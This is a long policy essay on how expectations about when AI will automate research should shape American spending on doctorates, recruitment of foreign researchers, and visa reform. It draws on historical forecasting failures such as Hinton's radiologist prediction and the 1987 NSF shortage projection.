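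Some proposals combine investments with very different lags. A scout who persuades a professor to move could add a working researcher within a year, while one who recruits a teenage mathematician might wait a decade. A green card for every STEM doctorate would end the wait for graduates already in the queue. It might also persuade students abroad to start an American doctorate, and their research careers would begin much later.

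The evidence on how many people a shorter green card queue would keep is mixed. Neufeld cites a 2018 study by Pooja Khosla, which found that each extra year of waiting cut the share of new PhDs who stayed by more than five percentage points. The effect must level off, as Neufeld suggests, because 87 per cent of Indian graduates stayed despite a very long queue. Cutting a year from a two-year queue might therefore keep more people than cutting a year from a twenty-year one.

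Neufeld also warns against abolishing the country limits on green cards, even though this would require no extra green cards. In a projection he cites, it would raise the expected EB-2 wait in 2030 from one year to 37 for most nationalities. Indians would wait less, but researchers from elsewhere might go to another country.

### What became of them

Congress has not adopted the NSCAI proposal. The House included a version in its 2022 bill on competition with China, but supporters could not persuade enough Republican senators. A bipartisan group then tried to use the annual defence bill to pass a narrower version, limited to industries critical to the economy or national security, according to Autospynews' *Путь миграции STEM получает новую жизнь в оборонном предложении*, a Russian-language copy of a July 2022 report. The CHIPS and Science Act became law that August without the exemption,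 and doctoral graduates still count towards the limit.

The DIGNIDAD Act, the nearest current proposal, offers less. It would make an American doctorate in science or health care count heavily towards an O-1 visa, which is temporary. Graduates could avoid the H-1B lottery within months of finishing, so the bill would help more in the fast case than its modest terms suggest, but they would still have to join the green card queue to stay permanently. The bill had more than 35 co-sponsors by spring 2026 but was still far from becoming law, according to Financial Express' *What is DIGNIDAD Act?*.

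Senator Tommy Tuberville's bill of September 2026 proposes a points system quite unlike Neufeld's pilot. It would replace the existing employment-based system and limit family immigration to spouses and minor children. Hindustan Times' *New Green Card bill targets employment visas, family immigration and lottery* (2026) reports that the bill had no co-sponsors two days later. Neufeld wants a points system to add green cards, and he warns that taking them from other categories could reduce total immigration.

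Neufeld has had more success with the H-1B, which he wanted to award strictly by pay instead of by lottery. In December 2025, DHS moved partway toward this by adopting a lottery weighted by pay. By contrast, a bill that Representative Chip Roy introduced in June 2026 would cut the maximum H-1B stay from six years to two, stop holders from using the visa as a route to a green card, and abolish post-study work permission, according to Business Standard's *Bill in US Congress seeks to end H-1B visa*.

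Reissuing unused green cards would be the most visible of IFP's recommendations, and there is no sign of it in the queues. A pilot for renewing visas inside the country had already ended in April 2024. The smaller recommendations are harder to track because agencies can change guidance or use more of a visa allotment without announcing it.

### Using up the existing stock

Most of the quick measures get people who are already trained to stay, move or change jobs, so they don't increase the number of trained researchers in the world. In 2023, 75 per cent of employment-based green cards went to people already in the United States. If 77 of every 100 foreign science and engineering PhDs stay anyway, perfect retention could keep only 23 more.

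Recruiting abroad draws on a larger group, but other countries want the same people. Canada offered 10,000 places to skilled workers stuck in the American immigration queue, and they filled within 48 hours. Moving people can still increase the world's research output. Neufeld cites a finding that migrant mathematicians were two to three times as productive in the United States as equally able ones in Canada. But only education increases the number of people available to recruit, and that takes years.

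### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a government has $100 million to divide between two programs, with invented prices. Recruiting established researchers costs $1 million each, and they start useful work after a year. Funding doctorates costs $500,000 for each researcher gained, with a six-year lag. The next table uses the same rates as the earlier present-value sums and assumes nothing is retained after automation. As before, v is a year of one researcher's work. Regret is how much less a budget produces in a given scenario than the best budget for that scenario.

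| Budget | Value, fast case | Value, slow case | Regret, fast case | Regret, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recruitment | 312v | 1,154v | 0 | 393v |
| All doctorates | 179v | 1,547v | 133v | 0 |
| Half on each | 245v | 1,350v | 67v | 197v |
| A quarter on recruitment, the rest on doctorates | 212v | 1,449v | 100v | 98v |

The last budget limits regret to about 100v in either case, but it doesn't have the highest average value. Spending everything on doctorates does better on average unless the fast case has a probability above 75 per cent. If a year of research counts three times as much in the fast case, that threshold falls to about 50 per cent, and the half-and-half budget becomes the safest of the four, with a regret of about 200v in each case.

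These results depend heavily on prices. Recruitment is better in both cases if a recruit costs less than about 1.5 times as much as a doctoral graduate, and doctorates are better in both if a recruit costs more than about 3.5 times as much. Timelines affect the choice only when the ratio is between those limits. If researchers retain 30 per cent of their value, the range shrinks to 1.4 to 1.6 times. At the prices in the table, doctorates would then be better even in the fast case. A government should therefore find out what an extra recruit costs before it spends much time on forecasts.

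The strongest reason to split the budget is that a government may run out of people to recruit. If only 50 suitable researchers would come, recruitment would produce 156v in the fast case and 577v in the slow one. Half the money would be left over, and spending it on doctorates would improve the result in both cases. Recruitment is also likely to get more expensive well before the last candidate accepts, because the people easiest to persuade come first.

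Visa reforms such as letting spouses work or clarifying an O-1A rule cost little beyond staff time, so a government can use them to prepare for fast AI while spending most of its training budget on the slow scenario. If it cannot get those reforms through, it has to prepare for fast AI with recruitment grants instead and will fund fewer doctoral places.

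## What happened when training followed earlier forecasts

Forecasts about skilled work have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1987 American officials predicted a shortage of scientists that never occurred. In 2016 a highly respected AI researcher predicted that radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, would soon be redundant. American employers now struggle to find enough of them.

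### Geoffrey Hinton's advice on radiologists

Hinton, the co-creator of AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of American radiologists has since grown by about 10 per cent. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

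Radiologists' pay has risen too, though much less after inflation. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of $571,000 for 2025. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts it at $520,000, which is 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so on the lower figure the real increase was only about a tenth, which makes pay weaker evidence of a shortage than the unfilled jobs.

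Training programmes did not follow Hinton's advice. They offered 1,090 radiology places in 2010 and 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The next table covers diagnostic radiology, the largest branch. It sums AuntMinnie's (2026) figures for doctors entering in their first or second year after medical school.

| Year | Places | Filled | Unfilled |
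|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 | 19 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 | 25 |

Applicants may have paid more attention to AI than the programmes did. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, counted 2,032 applicants in the latest round, 15.5 per cent fewer than in 2023, but these figures don't show why the number fell. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 medical students in São Paulo. Only 26 had considered radiology, and 11 of them had dropped the idea because of AI. American programmes still had more than three applicants for every two places in 2026.

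If the programmes had listened to Hinton and admitted nobody from 2017 on, the first missing class would have been that of 2022, because training takes at least five years. By 2026 the country would have lacked five classes of 1,100, or about 5,500 radiologists, equal to a seventh of the 38,306 who were practising in 2022.

Hinton's advice was too drastic even for somebody who believed his forecast. If he meant a 90 per cent chance of automation within ten years, at a constant hazard rate of 23 per cent a year, a doctor starting a five-year programme had nearly a one-in-three chance of finishing before AI took over. Training that doctor was still worthwhile if the benefit of a needed radiologist was a little more than twice the cost of an unneeded one.

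In 2025 Hinton said that he had been talking only about image analysis. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also helped make scans cheaper and faster, which is one reason caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

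The shortage also has causes unrelated to AI. Public funding limits the number of training places for doctors. ACR Bulletin, a radiologists' magazine, notes that Congress added 1,000 Medicare-funded places in 2021, the first increase since 1997, and that most of the first 200 went to primary care and mental health. Radiology programmes would have struggled to expand much faster even if they had foreseen the demand.

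### The scientists America was going to need

The National Science Foundation began studying the supply of scientists in 1984, at the request of the White House. In 1987 it projected a shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering between 1985 and 2010, according to testimony from Congress's auditors (Wells 1992, *NSF Review*). A slightly lower figure, 675,000, became famous.

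*Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) explains how Peter House, the analyst in charge, calculated the predicted shortfall. The college-age population was about to shrink, and House assumed that between 4 and 5 per cent of students would keep taking science and engineering degrees. He then treated the record number who had graduated between 1984 and 1986 as the number the country would need every year. The "shortfall" was the gap between that record and the smaller classes to come, so it did not depend on how many graduates employers would hire.

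Politicians and scientists used the figure anyway. Congress cited it in a 1990 law on science education as a reason to spend more. House and a co-author wrote that the figure had helped to justify President Reagan's proposal to double the foundation's budget, and that part of the increase was meant to produce PhDs faster. The Scientist's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists* reports that the president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science relied on a related forecast when asking the government for 3,000 new four-year doctoral fellowships.

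The forecast may have influenced immigration law too. Eisner reported at the time, in *U.S. Immigration Law Both Helps And Hinders Foreign Researchers*, that the Immigration Act of 1990 tripled the number of permanent visas for skilled workers. The Act also set the 140,000 level that still governs the green card queue. According to Streeter's *Major Declines in Admissions of Immigrant Scientists and Engineers*, the number of scientists and engineers receiving permanent visas had almost doubled to 23,534 by 1993. Part of that increase came from a separate law for Chinese students, and admissions fell back in 1994. Eric Weinstein, writing for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that the shortage studies gave Congress its public justification for the 1990 Act. His argument does not establish that Congress would have voted differently without them.

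*Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1992) reports that by April 1992 experts were telling a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had too many trained people. Wells contacted the nine people the foundation had named as reviewers of the study. Eight said they had given no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember. House said he had only meant to describe a hypothetical situation.

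The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) reviewed forecasts of this kind going back to the 1950s and concluded that nobody had produced accurate ones. It advised the National Science Foundation not to issue official forecasts, partly because an agency that funds scientists gains from predicting a shortage of them. It also warned against "gap" models, which ignore how students and employers respond to changes in pay. A claim that the country will need a fixed number of AI researchers in 2034 has the same fault, even if that number is zero.

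### The doubling of the NIH budget

Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Though not a forecast, the increase persuaded many students that biomedical research had a future. Congress then almost froze the budget. By 2007 the budget was worth 10.9 per cent less than in 2004, adjusted for the rising cost of research.

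Much of the harm fell on people who had trained during the boom, according to Freeman and Van Reenen's *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008). Laboratories had hired many more graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who then competed for a shrinking number of independent positions. NIH cut new awards by 20 per cent between 2003 and 2006. Researchers responded by applying more often, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award.

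The average age at which researchers won their first major NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 by 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize the doubling of the NIH budget for failing to reverse this trend, though they do not blame it for the rise, which had been under way for decades.

*Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) reports that many students who started biomedical doctorates during the boom graduated during the freeze, because the degree usually takes more than five years. For each extra place that NIH funded, about one extra student enrolled that same year. When NIH supported a larger share of students, fewer of them finished within six years, perhaps because programmes admitted weaker candidates or because funded students had less reason to hurry.

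A government that pays for AI doctorates can therefore expect to fill the places whatever happens to jobs later. Full classes would not show that students had considered automation and still thought a research career was a good choice.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend raising research budgets gradually. They also suggest adding money to each grant that universities would save to support researchers when budgets stop growing. A funder worried about automation could do the same with doctoral fellowships, giving students some protection if jobs disappeared during their training.

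### How students overshoot

Economists explain such booms and gluts with the cobweb model, named for the spiral they make on a graph of supply and demand. Freeman (1976) applied it to engineering in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*. High pay attracts many students at once. When they graduate together, pay falls, fewer students enrol, and the next classes are too small.

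Suppose 1,000 people a year finish doctorates in some field and start at $150,000 a year. Every ten extra graduates lower starting pay by $1,000, and every $1,000 of extra pay attracts five more students. Then demand for the field's work jumps, and starting pay for a class of 1,000 rises to $180,000. The table shows what happens next if a doctorate takes six years and everyone finishes.

| Students enrol in | Starting pay they see | Class size at graduation | Starting pay they get |
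|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $180,000 | 1,150 | $165,000 |
| Year 6 | $165,000 | 1,075 | $172,500 |
| Year 12 | $172,500 | 1,113 | $169,000 |

The number of graduates eventually settles at 1,100 and pay at $170,000. Students who could foresee this would enrol in the right numbers from the start. But pay stays at $180,000 until the first large class graduates, so too many students enrol for six years in a row.

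The swings are larger if students respond more strongly to pay. In the example, a 1 per cent rise in pay increases enrolment by 0.75 per cent. Blume-Kohout and Clack estimated an increase of 3.4 per cent for biomedical science, which would make each swing in the example bigger than the one before. Real markets are steadier because new graduates are a small part of the workforce and some people change fields.

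Radiology went through something similar a few years before Hinton spoke, when AI was not yet involved. Diagnostic Imaging's *Are We Training Too Many Radiologists?* reports that training places grew by 55 per cent between 1980 and 2007. Then older doctors postponed retirement because of the recession, insurers paid less for scans, and the perceived shortage became a perceived surplus. Offers to new recruits fell from nearly $450,000 to between $300,000 and $350,000.

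Economists disagree about how short-sighted students are. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand fits the American data reasonably well. *Cobweb versus rational expectations models*, a study of schoolteachers, found that a cobweb model, which assumes short-sighted students, fitted almost as well as one with forward-looking students, but the two gave very different results in simulations. Cycles in enrolment don't prove that students are short-sighted, because *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* shows that the numbers entering a profession can rise and fall even when everybody forecasts pay correctly.

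Immigration can shorten the cycle. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) points out that employers who can recruit engineers from abroad may wait a year for them instead of four, which reduces the swings in pay. If the government makes foreign recruitment harder, employers depend more on how well 18-year-olds predict the demand for engineers.

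### How students and employers are responding now

American students have started to move away from computing. In a survey by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025, 62 per cent of computing departments reported lower undergraduate enrolment. At the University of California, computer science enrolment fell 3 per cent in 2024 and 6 per cent in 2025. The San Diego campus, which had just opened a degree in AI, was an exception, so some students may be choosing a different branch of computing instead of leaving the field.

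Doctoral admissions also fell, by 15 per cent in 2026. The Institute of International Education found 17 per cent fewer new foreign students at American universities in autumn 2025 than a year before. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records up to mid-2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations.

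Visa rules, funding cuts and interest rates also changed in the same years, so AI may not explain all of this. Each should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | What it should reduce | What it should not directly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Applications to exposed subjects, from citizens and foreigners | Applications to safer subjects |
| Visa rules | New foreign students in most subjects | Applications from citizens |
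| Funding cuts | Doctoral places | The number of people applying |
| Higher interest rates | Hiring by firms that depend on borrowing or investors | Hiring elsewhere |

Visa rules are the most likely explanation for the fall in foreign students. Of the universities that reported a decline, 96 per cent blamed problems with visa applications. Students who feared AI would hurt their job prospects would also have had little reason to avoid American universities in particular, since a computing degree from Toronto would carry the same risk.

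Funding explains much of the fall in doctoral admissions. In October 2025, for example, Harvard reduced science PhD places by more than 75 per cent for two years, under pressure from federal cuts. Such reductions don't show how many people wanted the places, so applications would be a better guide to what students expect. In radiology, too, the number of applicants moved differently from the number of places.

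Interest rates and a tax change make the employment figures harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and advertisements for software jobs were already falling before ChatGPT appeared that November. A tax change the same year made it more expensive for companies to employ programmers on research. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hit all of a company's workers equally, but not if companies short of money dismissed their junior programmers first.

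The decline in undergraduate computing is the best candidate for an effect of AI, but it could be partly a cobweb, with students reacting to the trouble recent graduates are having finding work, whatever the reason. Students who avoid computing in 2026 would have graduated in 2030, or around 2036 if they went on to a doctorate. In the slow case, employers may be complaining of a shortage by then.

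### When the forecast is about research itself

Past mistakes did damage, but it was limited because employers still needed people. If too few students chose a field, pay rose and attracted more. Automated AI researchers could prevent that rise in pay. In the numerical example, pay would rise to $230,000 if only 500 people graduated. But if an AI could do the same work for $60,000 a year, pay would be capped at $60,000 however few people graduated, as in Restrepo's model. Choosing AI research because everyone else was leaving would therefore be a bad bet after automation, although it would be a good one in a cobweb.

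Radiologists also had protection that AI researchers lack. No insurer requires a licensed human to approve a new way of training a language model. A hospital that buys an AI system has to connect it to its records and decide who is responsible for a missed tumour, whereas an AI company could use an automated researcher at once. Radiologists still had other tasks after image analysis was automated, but an automated AI researcher would do everything a human researcher does. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most complex jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run, unless artificial general intelligence arrives.

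Radiology is also a famous example because Hinton's prediction failed. Telephone operators and typesetters did lose most of their jobs to machines, but people rarely mention them when they argue about Hinton. A fair estimate of how often such warnings come true would have to include both the warnings that came true and those that didn't, and three American episodes are far too few to base one on.

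Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than students and employers do. In 1987 the National Science Foundation knew no more about future demand than anybody else. By the same reasoning, a government should not cut training ahead of automation unless it has better information than students and employers. The argument is incomplete, because a government may also subsidise researchers for the benefits they bring to colleagues and companies.

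AI companies keep much of their evidence about automation confidential, so students choosing a doctorate cannot see it, and neither can most education ministries. A government that obtained this evidence by testing AI systems itself might be able to adjust the number of doctoral places before the job market changed. Without it, officials would rely on the same published forecasts as the students.

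## How beliefs about AI timelines enter the immigration debate

Executives, commentators and politicians use AI as an argument for or against immigration, but they seldom say when they expect it to have the effects they describe. Some expect AI to replace migrants. Others want to admit foreign researchers quickly because the next few years could decide which country leads in AI, and a few want fewer researchers so that AI develops more slowly. These arguments all depend on how fast AI improves or which jobs it can do first, but people with similar forecasts still disagree about whom to admit.

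### Will AI reduce the need for migrants?

The economist Tyler Cowen made an early version of this argument in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In a Bloomberg column excerpted in the Marginal Revolution post *How will AI change other policy debates?*, he predicted that immigration would become a less important issue. GPT-4 was already passing bar exams and medical tests, and he thought AI would soon add the equivalent of many millions of minds, but not bodies, to the American workforce.

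Cowen still favoured roughly tripling immigration, as he long had, but he now proposed a "bar-belled" intake concentrated on two groups: AI researchers and engineers, and construction workers and other low-wage labourers. He expected the researchers to build systems that could do the work of many other skilled immigrants, and the labourers to turn the resulting ideas into physical projects. Admitting humanities professors from Europe now seemed less vital to him.

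His ranking assumes that AI will replace other professionals at least as fully as it replaces AI researchers, which is doubtful because some of the fastest automation so far has been inside AI companies. The present-value formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a green card keeps someone in the country who would otherwise leave at once, and that, as before, AI researchers' work retains 30 per cent of its value and work in other fields retains 70 per cent. In the table, v is the value of a year of that person's own work.

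| Case | AI researcher | Researcher in another field | How many times as valuable the AI researcher's year must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.8v | 15.2v | 1.7 |
| Middle | 10.7v | 16.0v | 1.5 |
| Slow | 14.8v | 17.8v | 1.2 |

If AI research is automated sooner, an AI researcher has fewer years to contribute and must contribute more in each to deserve immigration priority over a chemist. The best researchers probably contribute enough. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) describes pay packages of more than $100 million for top researchers, although pay is only a rough guide to what the country gains. Priority for an ordinary machine-learning engineer is harder to defend if automation comes soon than if it comes later.

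Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, made a different argument in April 2024. He was a speaker at the World Economic Forum session *Investing amid Global Fracture*. According to The Sociable, he said that among developed countries "the big winners are countries that have shrinking populations". He argued that countries that let few people in would develop robots and AI quickly, and would have less social trouble when machines replaced people because the number of workers would be falling anyway.

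Fink was talking about labour in general, and his argument depends on machines taking over work about as fast as people retire. Japan is a good test because its working-age population has fallen by about 15 per cent since the mid-1990s and its companies are among the leading makers of industrial robots. The government nevertheless created a visa in 2019 for foreign workers in industries with shortages, such as farming, construction and care for the elderly. In March 2024, a month before Fink spoke, it raised the planned intake to 820,000 over five years, from 345,000 for the first five. Robots may eventually fill those jobs, but Japanese officials were not counting on that before 2029.

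Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further in a conversation with Fink at Davos in January 2026. He said AI made it "hard to imagine why we should have large-scale immigration", except for people with "a very specialized skill". Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) reports that he expected more than enough jobs for a country's own citizens, especially those with vocational training. He thought educated office workers would lose their jobs first (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and gave his own philosophy doctorate as an example of a qualification that would be hard to sell.

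Karp and Cowen both expected AI to replace office work before manual work. Cowen concluded that the United States would need more manual workers from abroad, while Karp thought its own citizens could do the work. Who is right depends on how quickly people can retrain. In *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs*, Munis (2026) reports that Karp considered battery technicians almost irreplaceable because a company could turn them into something different "very rapidly". But those technicians already work with their hands, so the example doesn't show how quickly office workers could learn a trade. Electricians' apprenticeships in the United States usually take four or five years, so if AI displaced a million office workers by 2029, the country could have mass unemployment and a shortage of electricians at the same time.

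Karp's exception for specialised skills clearly covers AI researchers today. He gave no end date for it, so his view supports cutting their visas only if you also believe that AI will soon do their jobs. Palantir sells AI software and counts the American immigration enforcement agency among its customers, so he has a commercial interest in both the AI and the immigration parts of his argument.

In September 2026 Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist at the Manhattan Institute, urged the political right to "accelerate robots, decelerate migration", and was explicit that he meant low-wage labour. Townhall (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he blames farms, hotels, builders and care companies for lobbying against tougher enforcement. He argued that those industries would have less reason to lobby if robots could do work that now pays $15 to $20 an hour.

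At those wages a full-time worker costs $30,000 to $40,000 a year. A robot working the same hours would have to cost less than that, including repairs and supervision, and pick fruit or wash an elderly patient as reliably as a person. Rufo did not say when he expected this. Until it happens, his plan depends on people who can improve robots, and many of the best candidates are foreign. Anyone who accepts the first half of his slogan therefore has a reason to admit robotics and AI researchers, at least for now.

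### Recruiting researchers while they still matter

Kraus argues that the United States depends on foreign researchers for its lead in AI. About 72 per cent of elite AI researchers took their first degree in another country. Six of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek built an impressive model with modest computing power, which Kraus attributes mainly to the skill of its staff. If he is right, a country that drives skilled researchers away could lose its lead even if it has the most chips.

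The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) argues that time is short. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded this think tank to advise on technological competition with China. Its *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent* describes AI as transforming work "on an accelerated timeline never previously seen" and argues that the country with the best researchers and developers will win in AI and AGI. The memorandum recommends removing the limits on green cards for exceptional talent if necessary.

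A short timeline does not by itself make a researcher more valuable. By the earlier estimates, if researchers retain none of their value once AI research is automated, keeping a working AI researcher is worth 4.0 years of research in the fast case and 12.5 in the slow case. Anyone who says talent matters more because AI is near must therefore think a year of research is worth at least three times as much in the fast case as in the slow case. If researchers retain 30 per cent of their value, a year needs to be worth only 1.7 times as much.

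A ratio of three would make sense if the first country to automate AI research gained a lasting advantage and a few more researchers could decide who came first. The advantage would be much smaller if rivals caught up within months. Kraus says China is already close behind, and he uses this to argue that Chinese spies have little left to steal. If China is that close, being first may also be worth less than SCSP assumes.

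The researchers also have to arrive before AI takes over research. Removing the limits on green cards requires an act of Congress, and exempt graduates would probably wait about three years in all. The chance that AI has not taken over research by then is 55 per cent in the fast case, but only 15 per cent at the hazard rate implied by the newest AI Futures forecast. That risk is another reason to start with the quicker O-1A changes.

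SCSP's other recommendations fit even less well with its warning. It proposes a Digital Service Academy, which would grant degrees and train technologists for the government. If Congress founded it in 2027 and it opened two years later, its first students would finish a four-year degree in 2033. The academy might still be a good idea, because the government will need people who understand AI even if AI does the research. But SCSP also expects AGI to let people with less training do technical work, which should make a long technical degree less valuable.

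People have argued before that there was no time to train Americans. During Trump's first term, CSET, the Georgetown research group, warned that immigration restrictions could make the United States a second-rate AI power "before long". It welcomed support for American-born talent but said this would take "years or decades to bear fruit". If Congress had responded by funding more doctorates in 2019, the first graduates would have started work around 2025, in time to build the current generation of AI systems. CSET was right that immigration would produce researchers sooner, but training would not have been too late, because the race was still going on when the students would have graduated.

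Other advocates call for immigration reform without relying on a deadline. Neufeld, of IFP, argues that the immigration laws do not fit the needs of today's economy, which would be a reason to change them whether AI research is automated in 2028 or 2060. Long timelines strengthen his case, because each researcher the country keeps would work for longer. He would have to revise it only if AI took over research before his reforms produced results.

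Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar case in October 2026, after the government stopped the company from sponsoring green cards. He warned against signals that would send "the most talented next wave" of AI engineers to other countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft President warns Trump’s H-1B, green card crackdown could drive tech talent*. But he also said that the vast majority of Microsoft's green card applications were for long-serving employees, who had to apply because the queue was so long. Those employees are the most useful if AI progress is fast, since they are already trained and at work, while the next wave matters more if progress is slow.

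### Restricting immigration to slow AI down

Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe argue instead that if foreign researchers speed up American AI, admitting fewer of them would slow it and leave more time to make it safe. A government could do this with powers it already has. One version would bar H-1B holders from working on AI while admitting other skilled workers as before. The idea has little support even among people who are very worried about AI, and its proponents sometimes take this as a sign that the worry is insincere.

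That accusation is weak, because someone can think AI is very dangerous and still expect the policy to fail. But supporters of immigration often accept its premise. *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that tighter visa rules would harm AI innovation both in the United States and worldwide. A person who wants AI to slow down could take that warning as a reason to support tighter rules.

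The usual reply is that companies will move the work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals that could not get H-1B visas hired more people at their foreign subsidiaries, mainly in Canada, India and China. She studied what happened after the annual H-1B limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and after the first visa lotteries a few years later. She estimated that companies hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they were refused, and that the most international companies hired about 0.9. Microsoft opened a development centre in Vancouver in 2007 partly to employ people who could not get American visas.

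Invented numbers can illustrate how much an immigration restriction might delay AI progress. Suppose the restriction immediately removes 10 per cent of the researchers at American AI companies, and each 1 per cent lost slows progress by half a per cent. Progress would then be about 5 per cent slower.

| Share of lost researchers replaced abroad | Delay to the fast median | Delay to the middle median | Delay to the slow median |
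|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 weeks | 19 weeks | 15 months |
| 40 per cent | 6 weeks | 11 weeks | 9 months |
| 90 per cent | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |

The delay is shortest in the fast case, where people who fear AI would want it most. The example also overstates the delay, because a restriction on new visas would cut the workforce gradually, and removing people would slow the research less as AI does more of it. But AI companies may find it harder to move their most secret work abroad than the multinationals in Glennon's study did, so her figures could overstate how much of that work would continue.

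Admitting foreign researchers may also increase total research by less than those researchers produce. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians working on the same subjects then published less, partly because the number of university posts was limited. If foreign AI researchers displaced Americans in the same way, keeping them out would do little to slow AI. The comparison is imperfect, since AI companies can create new jobs much more easily than mathematics departments can.

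A restriction would also exclude people who work on AI safety, unless officials could tell them apart from other AI researchers. Deciding what counts as AI would be difficult because statistical regression, which economists use routinely, is a basic method of machine learning. An economist whom officials did not consider an AI researcher could still help a technology company earn the money it spends on AI.

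Limiting low-wage immigration could speed up automation. The development economist Lant Pritchett argues that migration barriers lead companies to invent machines for jobs that people abroad would gladly do. When he made this argument in 2023, long-haul drivers earned about $23 an hour in America and about $4 in poorer countries, yet companies were spending heavily on driverless lorries. Fink expects the same effect and welcomes it, but for someone who wants AI to develop slowly, it is a reason to admit more drivers.

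Other people who want to be able to slow AI would admit more foreign researchers, especially from China. They argue that if nearly all advanced AI development took place in the United States, the US government could slow it without an agreement with China. This depends on a government willing to do so, and President Trump has not supported a slowdown. Attracting enough researchers to change where AI is developed also takes years. If AI progress is fast, they would probably arrive too late for the plan to work, and if it is slow, a different government might no longer want to slow AI.

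### Has any government acted on a timeline?

A belief about AI drives a policy only if the policy would have been different without that belief. Nobody can observe this directly, but it helps to check whether a proposal is older than the forecast its supporters cite, and whether its details fit that forecast.

SCSP's memo does badly on both counts. Its proposals for a Digital Service Academy and a reserve corps of technologists come from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which also wanted to loosen green card limits. The memo cites the approach of AGI to support ideas its sponsors already favoured when most forecasters expected AGI much later. That does not make them bad ideas, but it suggests that SCSP would still favour them if it expected AGI later.

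Trump's statements on immigration have not followed AI forecasts. In June 2024 the investor Jason Calacanis told him on a podcast that easier immigration would be critical to winning the AI race. Wang and Turner Lee (2025), writing for the Brookings Institution, report that Trump promised to support skilled immigration, partly to keep America's lead. His administration then created new barriers for foreign students. Over the next two years, the predicted dates for automated AI research moved later and then earlier, while immigration rules mostly became stricter.

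The White House also separated the two subjects in its own organisation. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said in the winter before the administration's first year that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy", according to Kraus. When Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was asked in July 2025 how the government would recruit the world's best AI researchers, he talked mostly about training electricians and other workers who build data centres. Near the end he said attracting top scientists mattered too, but he proposed no visa changes.

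Kraus concludes that AI talent is an afterthought in immigration policy, and officials' stated reasons support him. When Trump defended foreign workers in November 2025, saying "You do have to bring in talent", his example was a missile factory. The next day his staff stressed that the $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions would stop companies replacing Americans with cheaper labour, as INDIA New England News' *White House Clarifies H-1B Stance After Trump Defends Visa Program* reports.

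On 8 October 2026, the Labor Department stopped accepting labour certification applications from Microsoft, Adobe and six large IT companies. It said it would not process their pending applications either, so AI researchers at these companies were not exempt. Researchers with strong enough records can still apply through EB-1 or seek a national interest waiver.

Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of laying off Americans and replacing them with foreigners, but he presented no evidence of replacement, according to News India Times' *Trump Officials Block Microsoft's Access To Program For Employee Green Cards* (2026). He cited about 6,000 layoffs in a year and 6,300 employees on H-1B visas, as reported in IBTimes' *Vance Suspends Microsoft's PERM Filings*. He claimed this meant one and a half foreign workers for every American dismissed, but the figures give a ratio of 1.05. Microsoft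 says it mostly uses H-1B petitions to extend or change the status of existing employees.

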